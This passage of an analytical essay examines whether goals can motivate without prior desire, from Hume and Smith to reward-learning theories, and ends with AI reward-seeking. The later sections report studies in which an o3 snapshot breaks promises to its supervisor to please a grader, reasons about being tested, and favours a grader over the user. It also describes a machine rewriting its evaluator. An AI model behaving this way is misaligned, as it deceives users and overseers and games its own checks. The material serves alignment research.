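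Researchers could also remove the outside rewards by paying participants at the start, making the results truly anonymous and letting people leave or do something else whenever they liked. Grounding predicts that many would then lose interest in the fractals, unless they enjoyed the task itself. The rewards have to be absent before participants first hear of the goal. If researchers withdraw approval and payment only after participants have spent hours pursuing it, participants may well carry on, just as Parkinson's rats kept pressing for a cue after they no longer wanted sugar water. Both views could explain that persistence. Even with the right timing, participants would bring a habit of cooperation that no laboratory can remove.

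The source of the instruction is easier to change. The same words could come from a friendly experimenter, a rival whose approval the participant doesn't value, or a computer that picks the goal at random in front of her. If approval matters, how strongly the goal motivates her should vary with its source. Enjoyment of success needs a separate test, in which the goal image appears at random and so doesn't indicate whether she pressed the right key. If she still prefers the image immediately after someone names it as her goal, with nothing to succeed at and nobody to please, her preference would be hard to explain by grounding.

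Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, observe that computational theories of learning and decision-making often take goals as given. Experiments tend to do the same, since they start measuring once a volunteer has agreed to take part. In the blocks with fractals, the students gave up no points or money by pursuing the goal image, because the other outcome was another fractal. Berns and his colleagues tested how firmly people held their values by offering them money to give those values up. An experimenter could do the same here by letting one key produce the goal image and another produce a few pence, then raising the payment until people stop choosing the image.

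## Whether reasons or decisions can motivate without a prior desire

The students in these experiments had some motive for following instructions before anyone named a goal. Philosophers have asked whether anything could move a person without such a motive. Suppose somebody convinces the man in the shop that he has an excellent reason to choose trousers with an even number of belt loops. This belief might move him by itself, or it might move him only if it connects with something he already wants.

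According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, a belief never moves anyone by itself. To act, a person needs a desire for some end and a belief about how to achieve it. Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) is an influential modern defence. It concerns motivating reasons, the psychological states that explain what someone does, rather than normative reasons, the considerations that justify doing it. In *Reason and Desire* (1988), Smith uses Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and drinks from a glass that contains gin mixed with petrol. His desire and his false belief about the glass explain why he drinks, but he has no good reason to drink petrol.

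### From motives to desires

Smith's argument has three premises:

1. Anyone with a motivating reason has a goal.
2. Anyone with a goal is in a state that the world has to change to fit.
3. A state of that kind is a desire and not a belief.

The idea of fit comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She describes a man who shops with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record, because someone who finds that a belief doesn't match the world should change the belief. Desires are like the list. The woman who is saving for a house has no reason to stop wanting one when she notices that she doesn't own one, and she goes on saving.

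Some philosophers, including Jonathan Dancy, deny that motives are psychological states. Someone who helps a stranger usually thinks about the stranger's need rather than his own desire to help, so the need seems to be what moves him. Smith replies in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) that the need is in the foreground of the helper's thinking, while his desire and belief are in the background. He accepts that the need motivates the helper in a sense, but only because of those background states. He adds that agents who can't deliberate also act, and that explaining their actions requires psychological states.

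Habits are a harder case for the first premise. According to *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished paper on the psychology of motivation, a habitual action can be intentional even though the sight of a familiar cue triggers it directly. A woman who moved her kitchen bin last week may still carry a teabag to its old corner. Smith could say that she isn't acting for a reason. That seems right, but then his theory doesn't cover everything people do intentionally.

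The second premise depends on a metaphor, which Smith tried to replace with a test in 1994. Roughly, when a person seems to see that a window is open, a belief that it is shut tends to disappear, while a desire for it to be shut tends to last and disposes her to shut it.

*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) argues that this test is either circular or wrong. If perceiving that the window is open includes believing that it is, then Smith has used belief to explain what belief is. If it means only that the window looks open, the test misclassifies some beliefs. For example, an experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what look like puddles but still believes that the road is dry. It also misclassifies some desires. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, only while they are winning, so her desire for them to win disappears when she sees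 them losing, as a belief would.

Sobel and Copp also reject a version of the test based on how beliefs and desires ought to respond to the world. This version assumes that beliefs can be true while desires can only be satisfied, which is the difference it was supposed to explain. Smith's argument needs a definition precise enough to prove that no belief could play the role of a desire, and Sobel and Copp's examples suggest that he doesn't have one. The examples don't show that believing and wanting are the same, since most people can tell which of the two Sue is doing.

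The third premise is the most open to dispute. A woman may intend to go to a colleague's funeral without wanting to in the ordinary sense. Like a desire, her intention requires the world to change, so Smith could count it as one. *Moral Motivation*, a blog post, objects that if "desire" covers every state that leads to intentional action, the Humean theory becomes trivial. It argues that the theory is false on the ordinary meaning of the word, because people sometimes want to do something but refrain because they judge it unwise or unjust.

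A belief might even be a desire. McCormack (2023) discusses Alex Gregory's view that to desire to do something is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it. Suppose a woman's desire to phone her mother is the belief that she has reason to. The belief remains when she notices that she hasn't phoned, and it prompts her to do so, as a desire would. If she then learns that her mother is asleep, she drops it, as she would any false belief. Smith's test doesn't rule this out, because the belief is about whether she has a reason to phone, while what it disposes her to do is phone.

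Humeans usually answer with cases of depression. A depressed woman may still believe she has every reason to phone her mother and yet feel no inclination to, which suggests that belief and desire are separate states. Someone who shares Gregory's view could reply that she still has the desire but her depression keeps it from moving her. That is possible, but a desire that affects neither her actions nor her feelings would be hard to distinguish from a belief with no motivating force.

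### Desires that come from reasoning

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that someone who acts for a reason has a desire when she acts, not that she had one before she started thinking. Thomas Nagel relied on this distinction in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He agreed that a desire underlies every intentional action, but held that some desires are "arrived at by decision and after deliberation". For example, a man realises that his heel is resting on someone's gouty toe, and comes to want to move his heel. Nagel thought recognising a reason could produce such a desire without depending on an earlier one.

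Donald Davidson suggested that in cases like this people take the earlier desire for granted. The man presumably already wanted not to hurt anyone, and once he realised about his heel, he knew how to avoid it. Smith thinks ordinary ways of explaining behaviour are too unsystematic to decide between these accounts.

His own objection to Nagel is that a belief can't motivate a desire, though it may rationally explain one. If someone believes that it is Tuesday and that the bins go out on Tuesdays, she will conclude that the bins go out today. Her first two beliefs explain the third, but they aren't her motives for holding it. A "motivated belief" usually means something like wishful thinking. As with the beliefs about the bins, the man's belief about the toe could lead him to want to move his heel, even though a belief doesn't contain a goal.

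Smith concedes a great deal in this reply. He distinguishes two views on which reason requires people to help one another, and his theory of motivation is compatible with both. A "belief-rationalist" thinks that in a rational person, the belief that she can help someone get what he wants is enough to produce a desire to help. A "desire-rationalist" thinks that every fully rational person has a standing desire to promote what other people want, and works out from it whom to help and how. Both can explain why actual people sometimes don't want to help. They may not know that anyone needs help, or they may be too angry or distracted to respond rationally. Smith sees little reason to prefer one view to the other.

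Smith's version of the Humean theory therefore doesn't establish grounding. It requires a desire at the time of action, but that desire could have come from a belief rather than from reward.

It is also too easy to attribute an earlier desire after the fact, much like naming a hidden reward after an experiment. If the man had a standing desire not to hurt people, it should show elsewhere. He would watch where he stepped on a crowded train and be upset to learn he had trodden on somebody. If he had never shown any such concern but still wanted to move his heel, that would be some evidence for Nagel. It wouldn't refute Steven Byrnes, who could say that an innate social drive made the thought of moving attractive, even if moving served no earlier desire of the man's.

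### Korsgaard on what the sceptic assumes

Earlier desires can't explain every step a person takes from one state of mind to another. Suppose someone wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, but doesn't want to buy this one. All his beliefs may be true and well founded, so the fault isn't in his beliefs. Giving him a further desire to take the means to his ends wouldn't help, because he would still have to go from that desire to wanting this painting, which is the kind of step he is failing to take. So at least some steps must happen just because that is how a rational mind works.

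Smith agrees that people who fail in this way break a norm of practical reason, and that this norm doesn't reduce to norms for belief. He adds that the norm needs careful wording. In his example, he wants money and believes he could get it by killing his wife and collecting the insurance, but he isn't irrational for having no desire to kill her, given the other things he wants.

Christine Korsgaard developed this line of thought in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). As Russell explains in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, she distinguishes content scepticism, the doubt that reason by itself can give substantive guidance about what to choose, from motivational scepticism, the doubt that reason can be a motive. Some Humeans argue that since reason can't motivate, no principle of reason can tell people what to want.

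Korsgaard thinks this assumes what it must prove. Suppose it were a principle of reason that other people's wishes give everyone reason to help them. A rational person who believed that she could help somebody would then come to want to. The sceptic can deny that this is possible only if he already knows that there is no such principle. Nor can he prove that there is none by pointing to people who aren't moved by others' wishes, because Korsgaard claims only that a reason would move someone to the extent that she is rational. She lists rage, passion, depression, distraction, grief and illness among the things that could interfere.

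Smith disagrees with her about what follows. Even if the principle existed, he says, the belief would produce a desire, and the desire would be the motive. Motivational scepticism can therefore be true whatever principles of reason there are, so Humeans can't use it to show that there are none. Smith himself thinks that Hume was right about motivation but that morality still rests on reason. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that basic desires aren't arbitrary if everyone whose desires withstood reasoned criticism would share them. He now calls that approach a dead end, but he still accepts Hume's account of motivation.

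*Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), an early reply to Smith, argues that his original paper clarified the debate but missed the central issue and left the debate unsettled. The issue that matters for grounding is whether people can acquire a desire from a belief alone. Korsgaard's argument leaves this open because it concerns what would move a rational person, not how people's minds actually work.

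Even if Korsgaard is entirely right that reasoning alone can create a desire, that does little to show that an agent can be moved by an arbitrary objective. Reasoning would create desires for goals that people have reason to pursue, and the speaker in the belt-loop conversation had run out of reasons by his second answer.

### Commitments

A decision may seem better suited to arbitrary goals than an argument, because people can decide even when the reasons don't settle the matter. Ruth Chang argues in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) that a commitment can create a reason. Suppose a woman has to choose between a career in law and one in music. Neither seems better to her, but they aren't exactly equal, because a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't settle the question. Chang calls such options "on a par". The reasons that don't depend on the woman's will don't settle her choice.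 On Chang's view, she can put her will behind music and so give herself a new reason to choose it.

The will can create a reason only when the agent's other reasons don't settle the choice. If the man in the shop finds two equally good pairs of trousers at the same price, perhaps he could commit himself to even numbers and so have a reason to take the pair with six loops. But if that pair costs five pounds more and has no other advantage, the reasons he already has favour the cheaper pair, and his will can't change that.

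Creating a reason doesn't necessarily create a motive. The woman might commit herself to music, have excellent reason to practise, and still spend the morning in bed. If she does get up and practise, she is probably moved by an intention she formed when she committed herself. *Liking versus Wanting* describes intentions and goals as states that aren't feelings and can guide further planning without them. For example, when someone in a stuffy room decides to open the window, her intention sets off a series of increasingly detailed movements that depend on where she is sitting and the shape of the handle.

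A decision can therefore create a new motive, and Smith can accept this, since an intention requires the world to change. It is less clear that a decision can do so without any prior desire. *Liking versus Wanting* describes one common way of deciding, in which people imagine their options and respond to each with feeling. The woman was already attracted to both careers, and her commitment settled which attraction she would act on. The man choosing between two equally good pairs of trousers already wanted a pair. The decision did not have to supply all of the motive in either case. If the woman resolved to give up both careers and devote her life to even-looped trousers, her decision would have to supply all of it, and Chang's argument does not show that it could.

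### The saucer of mud and the radios

Anscombe doubted that a person could want just anything. In *Intention*, she suggests telling somebody "I want a saucer of mud". The listener will probably ask what for, and the speaker should answer that he just wants it. Anscombe expects the listener to keep looking for something desirable about the mud. Perhaps it is a symbol, or the speaker finds it delightful, or he wants something to call his own. If he rejects every such suggestion and insists that he merely happens to want it, she thinks he is talking nonsense.

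The speaker who says he wants a saucer of mud could be disposed to get it while seeing nothing good about having it. He could fetch a saucer, go out to the garden and fill it, which would be good evidence of the disposition. Anscombe herself regarded trying to get something as the most basic sign of wanting it. If a person can want something without seeing any good in it, as a Humean would say, then the speaker wants the mud and his want is merely strange. If wanting something requires seeing some good in it, as Anscombe thought, then he has an urge that he has misdescribed as a want.

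In Warren Quinn's example from *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), the speaker doesn't even claim to want something. Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio that he sees is off. He has no further purpose, such as hearing music or the news or avoiding silence. The state passes Smith's test for a desire, since it persists when he sees that a radio is off and disposes him to turn the radio on. Quinn argues that the state nevertheless gives him no reason to do so, not even a weak one.

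Quinn was arguing against the view that desires justify actions merely by disposing people to perform them. Smith's argument is about what explains actions, so he can agree that the radio man has a motive but no justification. Smith also denies that people must see some good in whatever moves them. An especially perverse person might do something precisely because it is cruel, while knowing that its cruelty counts against it.

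It is less obvious that the radio man wants the radios to be on. As Quinn describes him, he needn't enjoy turning them on or be disappointed when somebody leads him out of a shop full of radios that are off. He is disposed to turn them on, but he may not want them on, and he doesn't see turning them on as worth doing. The depressed woman, by contrast, sees phoning her mother as worth doing but isn't disposed to do it. If the speaker in the belt-loop conversation had found a persuasive argument, the man in the shop might have ended up like her, convinced but not moved to act.

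These examples make it plausible that a human could have a pointless goal, but they don't show how someone could acquire one. A brain injury might leave a man with the habit Quinn describes, but nobody would expect to produce it by telling him that radios ought to be on.

### The reward theory of desire

Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire could explain what the radio man lacks. He set it out in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). People usually recognise desires by their connection with action and pleasure. In Schroeder's view, desires also have a third feature, that the things people desire act as rewards in learning. He argues that this feature is the essence of desire, and that action and pleasure are its usual effects. He reasons as chemists do about water, which people first recognised by its look and taste, although its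 chemical structure is what makes it water.

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. On Schroeder's theory, someone has an intrinsic desire for an outcome if her brain treats that outcome as a reward. This means that when she perceives or thinks that the outcome has come about, her mental representation of it tends to contribute to the signal that drives reward learning. She can have such a desire without being disposed to act on it. Schroeder's example is someone who wants a committee to decide in his favour entirely on its own, so that doing anything to bring this about would prevent what he wants.

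Schroeder's theory differs from the claim that reward causes desires. Suppose the woman saving for a house wants it for its own sake. On the causal claim, past experiences of warmth and approval made the idea of the house attractive. On Schroeder's theory, her wanting the house consists in her brain's present tendency to treat owning it as a reward, however that tendency arose. If a surgeon had created the tendency overnight, she would want the house just as much, without any history of reward. If the tendency faded, she would no longer want the house, whatever her history. The theory also doesn't imply that she wants the learning signal, since her brain treats owning the house as the reward.

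On this theory, the man in Quinn's example wants radios to be on if a radio coming on contributes to his learning signal, however silly that desire is. If it contributes nothing, he has a disposition to turn radios on but no intrinsic desire. The same applies to the mud. The theory therefore allows someone to want something without seeing it as worth having.

The theory could even count against grounding. If the participants in the experiments by McDougle and colleagues weren't pursuing their goal images merely as a means to something else, the reward-like signals in their brains might mean that a label had given them a brief intrinsic desire. This desire would consist in treating the image as a reward, but it wouldn't have come from a history of reward. But the signals could also have occurred because the participants liked being right.

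One objection to Schroeder's theory is that beings very different from us could have desires without learning from reward. An alien might be born knowing everything it will ever need to know. It might plan carefully, work hard for what it seeks and be delighted when it succeeds, without success ever changing its later behaviour. Most people would say that this alien has desires. Schroeder can answer that his theory describes what desire is in humans and similar animals, just as chemists discovered what water is by studying water. But this answer is weaker for desire than for water, because people identify desires by their effects on someone's life. If neuroscientists found that reward learning works differently from how they now think, nobody would conclude that people had never wanted anything.

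### Wanting without liking

Schroeder's theory is most attractive if one brain system underlies learning, action and pleasure. *Liking versus Wanting* reviews work by Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach which suggests that these are partly separate. When researchers stimulate one area in an animal's ventral striatum, the animal enjoys its food more, as measured by a lip-smacking reaction that rats share with human infants, but doesn't eat more. When they suppress that area, the animal enjoys the food less but eats the same amount. When they stimulate a different area, the animal eats more vigorously and works harder for food without showing more signs of pleasure. The paper adds that the networks involved in learning from reward are partly separate from those involved in pleasure and motivation.

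In some older experiments, people could press a button that delivered a brief current near the striatum through electrodes in their brains. They pressed it almost continually, sometimes doing nothing else. According to later reviews, they showed little sign of enjoyment and mainly felt an urge to press the button again, although researchers at first thought they had found the brain's pleasure centre.

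Some people in the late stages of addiction seem to be in a similar state. They can feel a powerful urge to take a drug that they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy. *Liking versus Wanting* concludes that such an addict has a goal, which part of his reward system created directly, without making the drug seem good to him. The paper argues that the urge isn't merely a habit, because an addict who usually injects a drug may be satisfied with snorting it, and becomes upset if he can't get it at all. It also isn't like the urge to run from a bear, since he may make elaborate plans to obtain the drug. A milder example in the paper is someone who is bored with solitaire and would quite like to get back to work, but starts another game anyway.

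The addict is therefore a real counterpart of the man who wants mud. He pursues something for its own sake without seeing anything good in it, although he may also want relief from the urge. This is good evidence against the view that people always choose what they expect to like. It is also a problem for Smith, who holds that an intrinsic desire includes both a disposition to be pleased by something and a disposition to bring it about. If these can exist separately, the addict has only part of what Smith calls an intrinsic desire, yet that part still moves him.

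The evidence is less of a problem for Schroeder, who can say that an outcome may still act as a reward in learning after it stops giving pleasure. But if learning can also separate from wanting, an animal's reward signal could stop matching what it works for, and Schroeder would have to say that the animal no longer desires what it is working hard to get.

This evidence is compatible with grounding as a claim about an agent's history. *Liking versus Wanting* allows that adopting a goal may always depend on earlier learning from reward, and an addict's history with his drug is an example. The paper uses "valence" for liking, whereas Byrnes uses it for the signal that keeps a thought in mind. The addict's thought of the drug can therefore have positive valence in Byrnes's sense even though he expects no pleasure.

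### Values in how people divide up their options

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), Sara Aronowitz argues that reward signals leave out part of what people value. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha's conscious thoughts, feelings and choices are now secular. But when she plans her week, she still separates the Sabbath from the other days, and when she plans lunch, she asks whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz thinks Masha still partly values her former way of life, because it shapes how she divides up her options. Aronowitz calls such a division a state space.

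The question Masha asks herself can change what she eats. If she had asked whether she wanted something spicy, she might have chosen a different meal, even with the same tastes and the same food in the kitchen.

A reward theorist could treat the divisions as mere tools for getting what a person wants. Aronowitz explains how that would work for an agent whose only aim is to get out of hedge mazes quickly. The best way for it to represent a maze is the one with the highest value on this measure:

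value of a representation = expected value of the best plan made with it − cost of using it.

Suppose a detailed three-dimensional model leads to a plan worth 10 but takes effort worth 6 to use, while a simple floor plan leads to a plan worth 9 and takes effort worth 1. The floor plan is better, with a net value of 8 rather than 4. But if the agent had to trim the hedges, it would need to represent their height, and a floor plan would be nearly useless. Such an agent's aim determines how it divides up the world, so those divisions add nothing to what it values.

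In people, many other things also affect the divisions. French speakers tend to use a new verb when they describe someone changing direction, whereas German speakers often use one verb for the whole movement. In an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018), participants watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when the direction of movement changed. Aronowitz adds that memories are slow to change, and that reorganising them every time a person's values changed would take a great deal of effort. She concludes that the divisions are partly independent of current rewards and are themselves part of what a person values.

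The experiment supports Aronowitz's claim that the divisions have other sources, but it does little to show that those sources are values, since nobody would say that French speakers care more about changes of direction. Masha's case is closer to what Aronowitz needs, but it is imaginary, and she says she knows of no study that has tested whether people's past values survive in this way.

Aronowitz's view differs from a pure reward theory in its consequences for how people should change. Hamza wants to protect birds, but when he buys windows he considers only whether to get single or double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating matters more to birds. On a pure reward theory, he values birds fully and has thought badly about windows. Aronowitz calls him ambivalent if he regularly plans like this, and thinks he could become consistent either by changing how he plans or by caring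 less about birds. Zaid starts out indifferent to birds but picks up his brother's habit of planning around them. Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to start caring about them.

Something similar could happen to the man in the shop. If his brother always sorted trousers by whether they had an odd or even number of belt loops, the man might begin to do the same without having found even numbers attractive. He might then buy more pairs with an even number because he looked through that pile first. On Aronowitz's view, he would have begun to value even numbers a little. But the sorting wouldn't motivate him to go to the shop, and if an assistant handed him a pair with seven loops that fitted better, he would probably take it.

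## Whether the agent wants reward, "my utility" or things in the world

Even if all of a person's desires came from reward, it wouldn't follow that reward is what she really desires. A man may love fish stew because his grandmother used to make it for him, and still want only the stew when he orders it in a restaurant.

The oldest version of this dispute concerns pleasure, which isn't quite the same as reward. Psychological hedonists hold that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure. Joseph Butler argued against them in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). A hungry man enjoys eating food but not swallowing a stone, and Butler thought this was because he has an appetite for food and none for stones. On this view, the pleasure of eating depends on a desire for food, and a person who desired only pleasure would have nothing to take pleasure in.

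The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out a gap in this argument in 1992. The man's desire for food may explain why he enjoys eating, but a desire for pleasure might still explain why he desires food. Some pleasures also come before any desire for the thing that causes them, as when a baby first tastes sugar. Butler's distinction between wanting food and wanting the pleasure of eating still holds, though he didn't refute hedonism. A hedonist has to show that people want food because they want pleasure.

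John Stuart Mill described in *Utilitarianism* (1861) how a desire can change its object. People first want money for what it will buy. Because money so often accompanies things they enjoy, they come to want it for itself, and some would rather have it than spend it. Mill thought people could come to love virtue in the same way. He reconciled this with his hedonism by saying that money had become part of a miser's happiness. But if happiness includes everything a person wants for its own sake, saying that a miser wants happiness adds little to saying that he wants money.

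In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport turned Mill's observation into a general principle he called the functional autonomy of motives. In one of his examples, a man learns to love the sea while earning his living as a sailor, and still longs for it when he is a rich banker who no longer needs a sailor's wages. Allport compared such a motive to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer feeds on it. But the sea may also have brought the man excitement and friends, and he may miss those. Parkinson's rats are better evidence, because the experimenters knew what had made the cue attractive, and the rats kept pressing for it after they no longer wanted sugar water.

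### What reward does to a learner

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a similar argument about machines. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning generally won't turn highly intelligent agents into reward optimisers, though many researchers expect it to.

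Turner's argument starts with someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in her brain, and a process called credit assignment identifies the recent thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts were probably about seeing her friends, the shop being nearby and lifting the slice to her mouth. Reward strengthens these thoughts without producing any thoughts about reward. If she had been thinking "eating this will activate my reward circuitry", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, making her slightly more of a reward seeker. Turner considers this the most direct route to reward-seeking, but it requires an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

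He then describes a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the robot later discovers what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press it again, but its training has given it no motive to want that. It has learned to care about rubbish going into the bin. It can also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, so less rubbish would end up in the bin. This gives it the same kind of reason not to press the button that Gandhi had for refusing the pill.

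Turner rejects the objection that, since training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it should produce agents that want reward. He compares training to evolution, which selected for passing on genes, though people mostly don't have that as their aim. He also imagines a training environment in which the agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Training then selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects, so it doesn't favour agents that want reward over agents that want to reach the goal or red objects.

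Another objection is that some learning algorithms provably end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. In one of them, value spreads back step by step, as it did from C to A in the three-place walk. If there were an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world, an agent that met the theorem's conditions would eventually set off to get it. Turner replies that real agents don't meet those conditions. Trying every action at least once would soon kill an agent, and an agent that never tries the drug doesn't learn how rewarding it is.

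Turner concedes that he was writing about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies to act without using a world model to plan, and that he had not analysed language models that learn from text before they receive any reward. He also concedes that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat pizza without the pleasure. He expects intelligent agents to develop some desire for reward, but a weak one compared with their other desires.

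### Weak and strong wireheading drives

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about agents that do plan with a world model. He divides such an agent into a planner with desires and a simple process that edits those desires. If the planner wants something with a strength of 10 and it brings a reward of −5, the editing process reduces the desire. Over time the agent tends to get more reward, but at any moment the planner acts on its current desires. Byrnes complains that even experts sometimes talk as if such agents planned to maximise future reward.

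Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a wish for more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, a wish for reward and nothing else. When a reward arrives unexpectedly, the editing process gives credit to whatever the agent is thinking about. Sometimes that is the good feeling, but often it is something else, such as food or a friend. Byrnes therefore expects a weak drive to be common and a strong one to be rare, and he thinks this is roughly what we find in people.

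He gives two reasons why the reward signal may get little credit. First, if credit goes mainly to what comes just before an unexpected reward, the signal arrives too late. Second, a concept that already predicts a reward can prevent later concepts from gaining value. Suppose a child has learned that sweets bring a reward of 1, so her learned value for them is also 1. Years later, a biology teacher explains that certain signals in her brain accompany the same reward. When she next eats a sweet, the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0, so her brain doesn't learn to value the signals. Psychologists call this blocking. It wouldn't protect her from a device that produced a larger reward than she expected, because the error would then be positive.

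### The heroin example

A drug can produce such a reward, which is why a reader of *Human preferences as RL critic values* used heroin to challenge Seth Herd's account. Herd replied that the man's critic gives a low value to withdrawal and a ruined life. The reader answered that the man's avoidance of heroin was learned behaviour, shaped by his critic over his lifetime, and that it now conflicted with how the same critic would respond if he took the drug.

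In this exchange, the reader mostly uses "critic" for whatever would respond to the heroin, which this report calls primary reward. Herd uses it for the estimate that guides planning, which this report calls learned value. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the man's learned value for taking heroin is −2, and a dose would bring a reward of 10. He plans with the −2, so he refuses. If he took a dose anyway, the error, ignoring later effects, would be 10 − (−2) = 12. With a learning rate of 0.5, his learned value would rise to −2 + 0.5·12 = 4, and he might then seek the drug. He can foresee this change while he still dislikes the prospect, which gives him another reason to refuse.

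The reader concluded that nobody could work out what he values by removing his reward circuitry and studying it separately. He reasoned that the circuitry would rate heroin very highly, while the part of his brain that selects actions would store his aversion to it. He thought innate rewards evolved to lead people to useful habits, like a trail of breadcrumbs, and that people need not value the crumbs themselves. Herd thought both parts would store the aversion, and that the critic remained in control except for errors of generalisation.

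Wherever the brain stores the aversion, the size of the reward that something would bring doesn't determine whether a person wants it. The example doesn't rule out wanting reward for its own sake. After enough doses, a user may want the feeling more than anything else, and then has something close to Byrnes's strong drive.

### Models that reason about their graders

Recent evidence comes from language models. Late in training, many of these models attempt tasks, an automated grader scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers can often read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

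*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published by OpenAI, examined snapshots of the company's o3 model from a stage before any safety training. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage, although its training had included no tests of that kind. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on ordinary engineering tests. In a test that gave the model an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming steadily increased while the chains of thought stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

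In one transcript, the model considers which answer would "maximize final reward". But a model can think about reward without wanting it, just as a student can think about a marking scheme because she wants to become a doctor. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that this reasoning may be hard to classify as terminal (aimed at reward for its own sake) or instrumental (aimed at something reward helps to get). *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an attempt to tell the two apart. The model reasoned at such length about what its examiners wanted it to think that its reasoning could be interpreted in almost any way.

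Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked at behaviour instead. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers put these claims into training documents because a model that reads them in a prompt may disbelieve them or realise that it is being tested. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor.

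| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would have kept its promise in the first condition and broken it in the second. The late snapshot did the opposite, following the grader in both, with a gap of 78 percentage points against 16 for the early snapshot. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding tests with trivial preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to documents.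 They also tested a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests to get a high score. The grader's supposed preferences shifted its behaviour by 86 points on average, against 33 for the ordinary version.

These results count against part of Turner's prediction. He expected thoughts about reward to have a minor influence, but in the late snapshot beliefs about the grader had a very large one. His own argument may explain this, because the rubbish robot had no thoughts about its button for training to strengthen, whereas a language model has been trained on a lot of text about exams, scores and judges before it receives its first reward. Turner also noted that if training covers many kinds of task, every one could strengthen thoughts about reward, while only mazes would strengthen a skill such as maze-solving. Højmark and colleagues similarly expect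 more reinforcement learning to produce more reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps in many environments.

The results don't show that these models are reward optimisers by Turner's definition. In the promise test, a model that thinks the grader rewards completion doesn't have to choose between completing the task and pleasing the grader. One transcript comes closer, because the user asks for an odd number but the model sees data about a grader that rewards even numbers, and it satisfies the grader instead of the user. But Højmark and colleagues say that they cherry-picked their transcripts. Their measure also counts a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader only to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification.

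Turner's more basic claim, that reward can shape an agent without becoming its aim, still stands. Højmark and colleagues themselves cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, where the coin had been. Whether a particular agent comes to want reward is therefore an empirical question, and the answer can change during training.

It isn't clear how much of this remains in the models that people use. According to OpenAI, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% in the late snapshot to 2.7% in the released o3, but on an impossible coding task it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would stop the model from being deployed, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Where metagaming fell, the model may have acquired better motives or just stopped writing these thoughts down. In samples of real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming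 in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT turns, although these figures come from different models.

### Two ways to maximise a score

"Maximise my utility" has an ambiguity like the one between wanting stew and wanting the pleasure of stew. Suppose the paperclip machine can spend the afternoon making 100 paperclips, or it can spend it rewriting its evaluator so that it reads 1,000 whatever happens, in which case it makes none. One kind of machine scores each plan with the function it has now:

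score of a plan = expected value of U_now(outcome).

Making paperclips scores 100. Rewriting the evaluator scores 0, because U_now counts paperclips and that future contains none. The machine can predict perfectly well that the evaluator would read 1,000, but U_now gives no points for readings. So it makes paperclips. Another kind of machine tries to make the reading high:

score of a plan = expected value of U_later(outcome),

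where U_later is whichever function the machine will contain after carrying out the plan. Making paperclips still scores 100, but rewriting the evaluator scores 1,000, so it rewrites the evaluator.

An observer might not be able to tell these machines apart. If the second machine thinks it has only a 5% chance of getting past the security on its evaluator, and failure would leave it with a reading of 0, the expected reading from rewriting is 0.05·1,000 = 50, so it makes paperclips like the first. It switches to rewriting once its chance of success exceeds 10%. Højmark and colleagues faced the same problem with language models, since a model that wants the grader's approval and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

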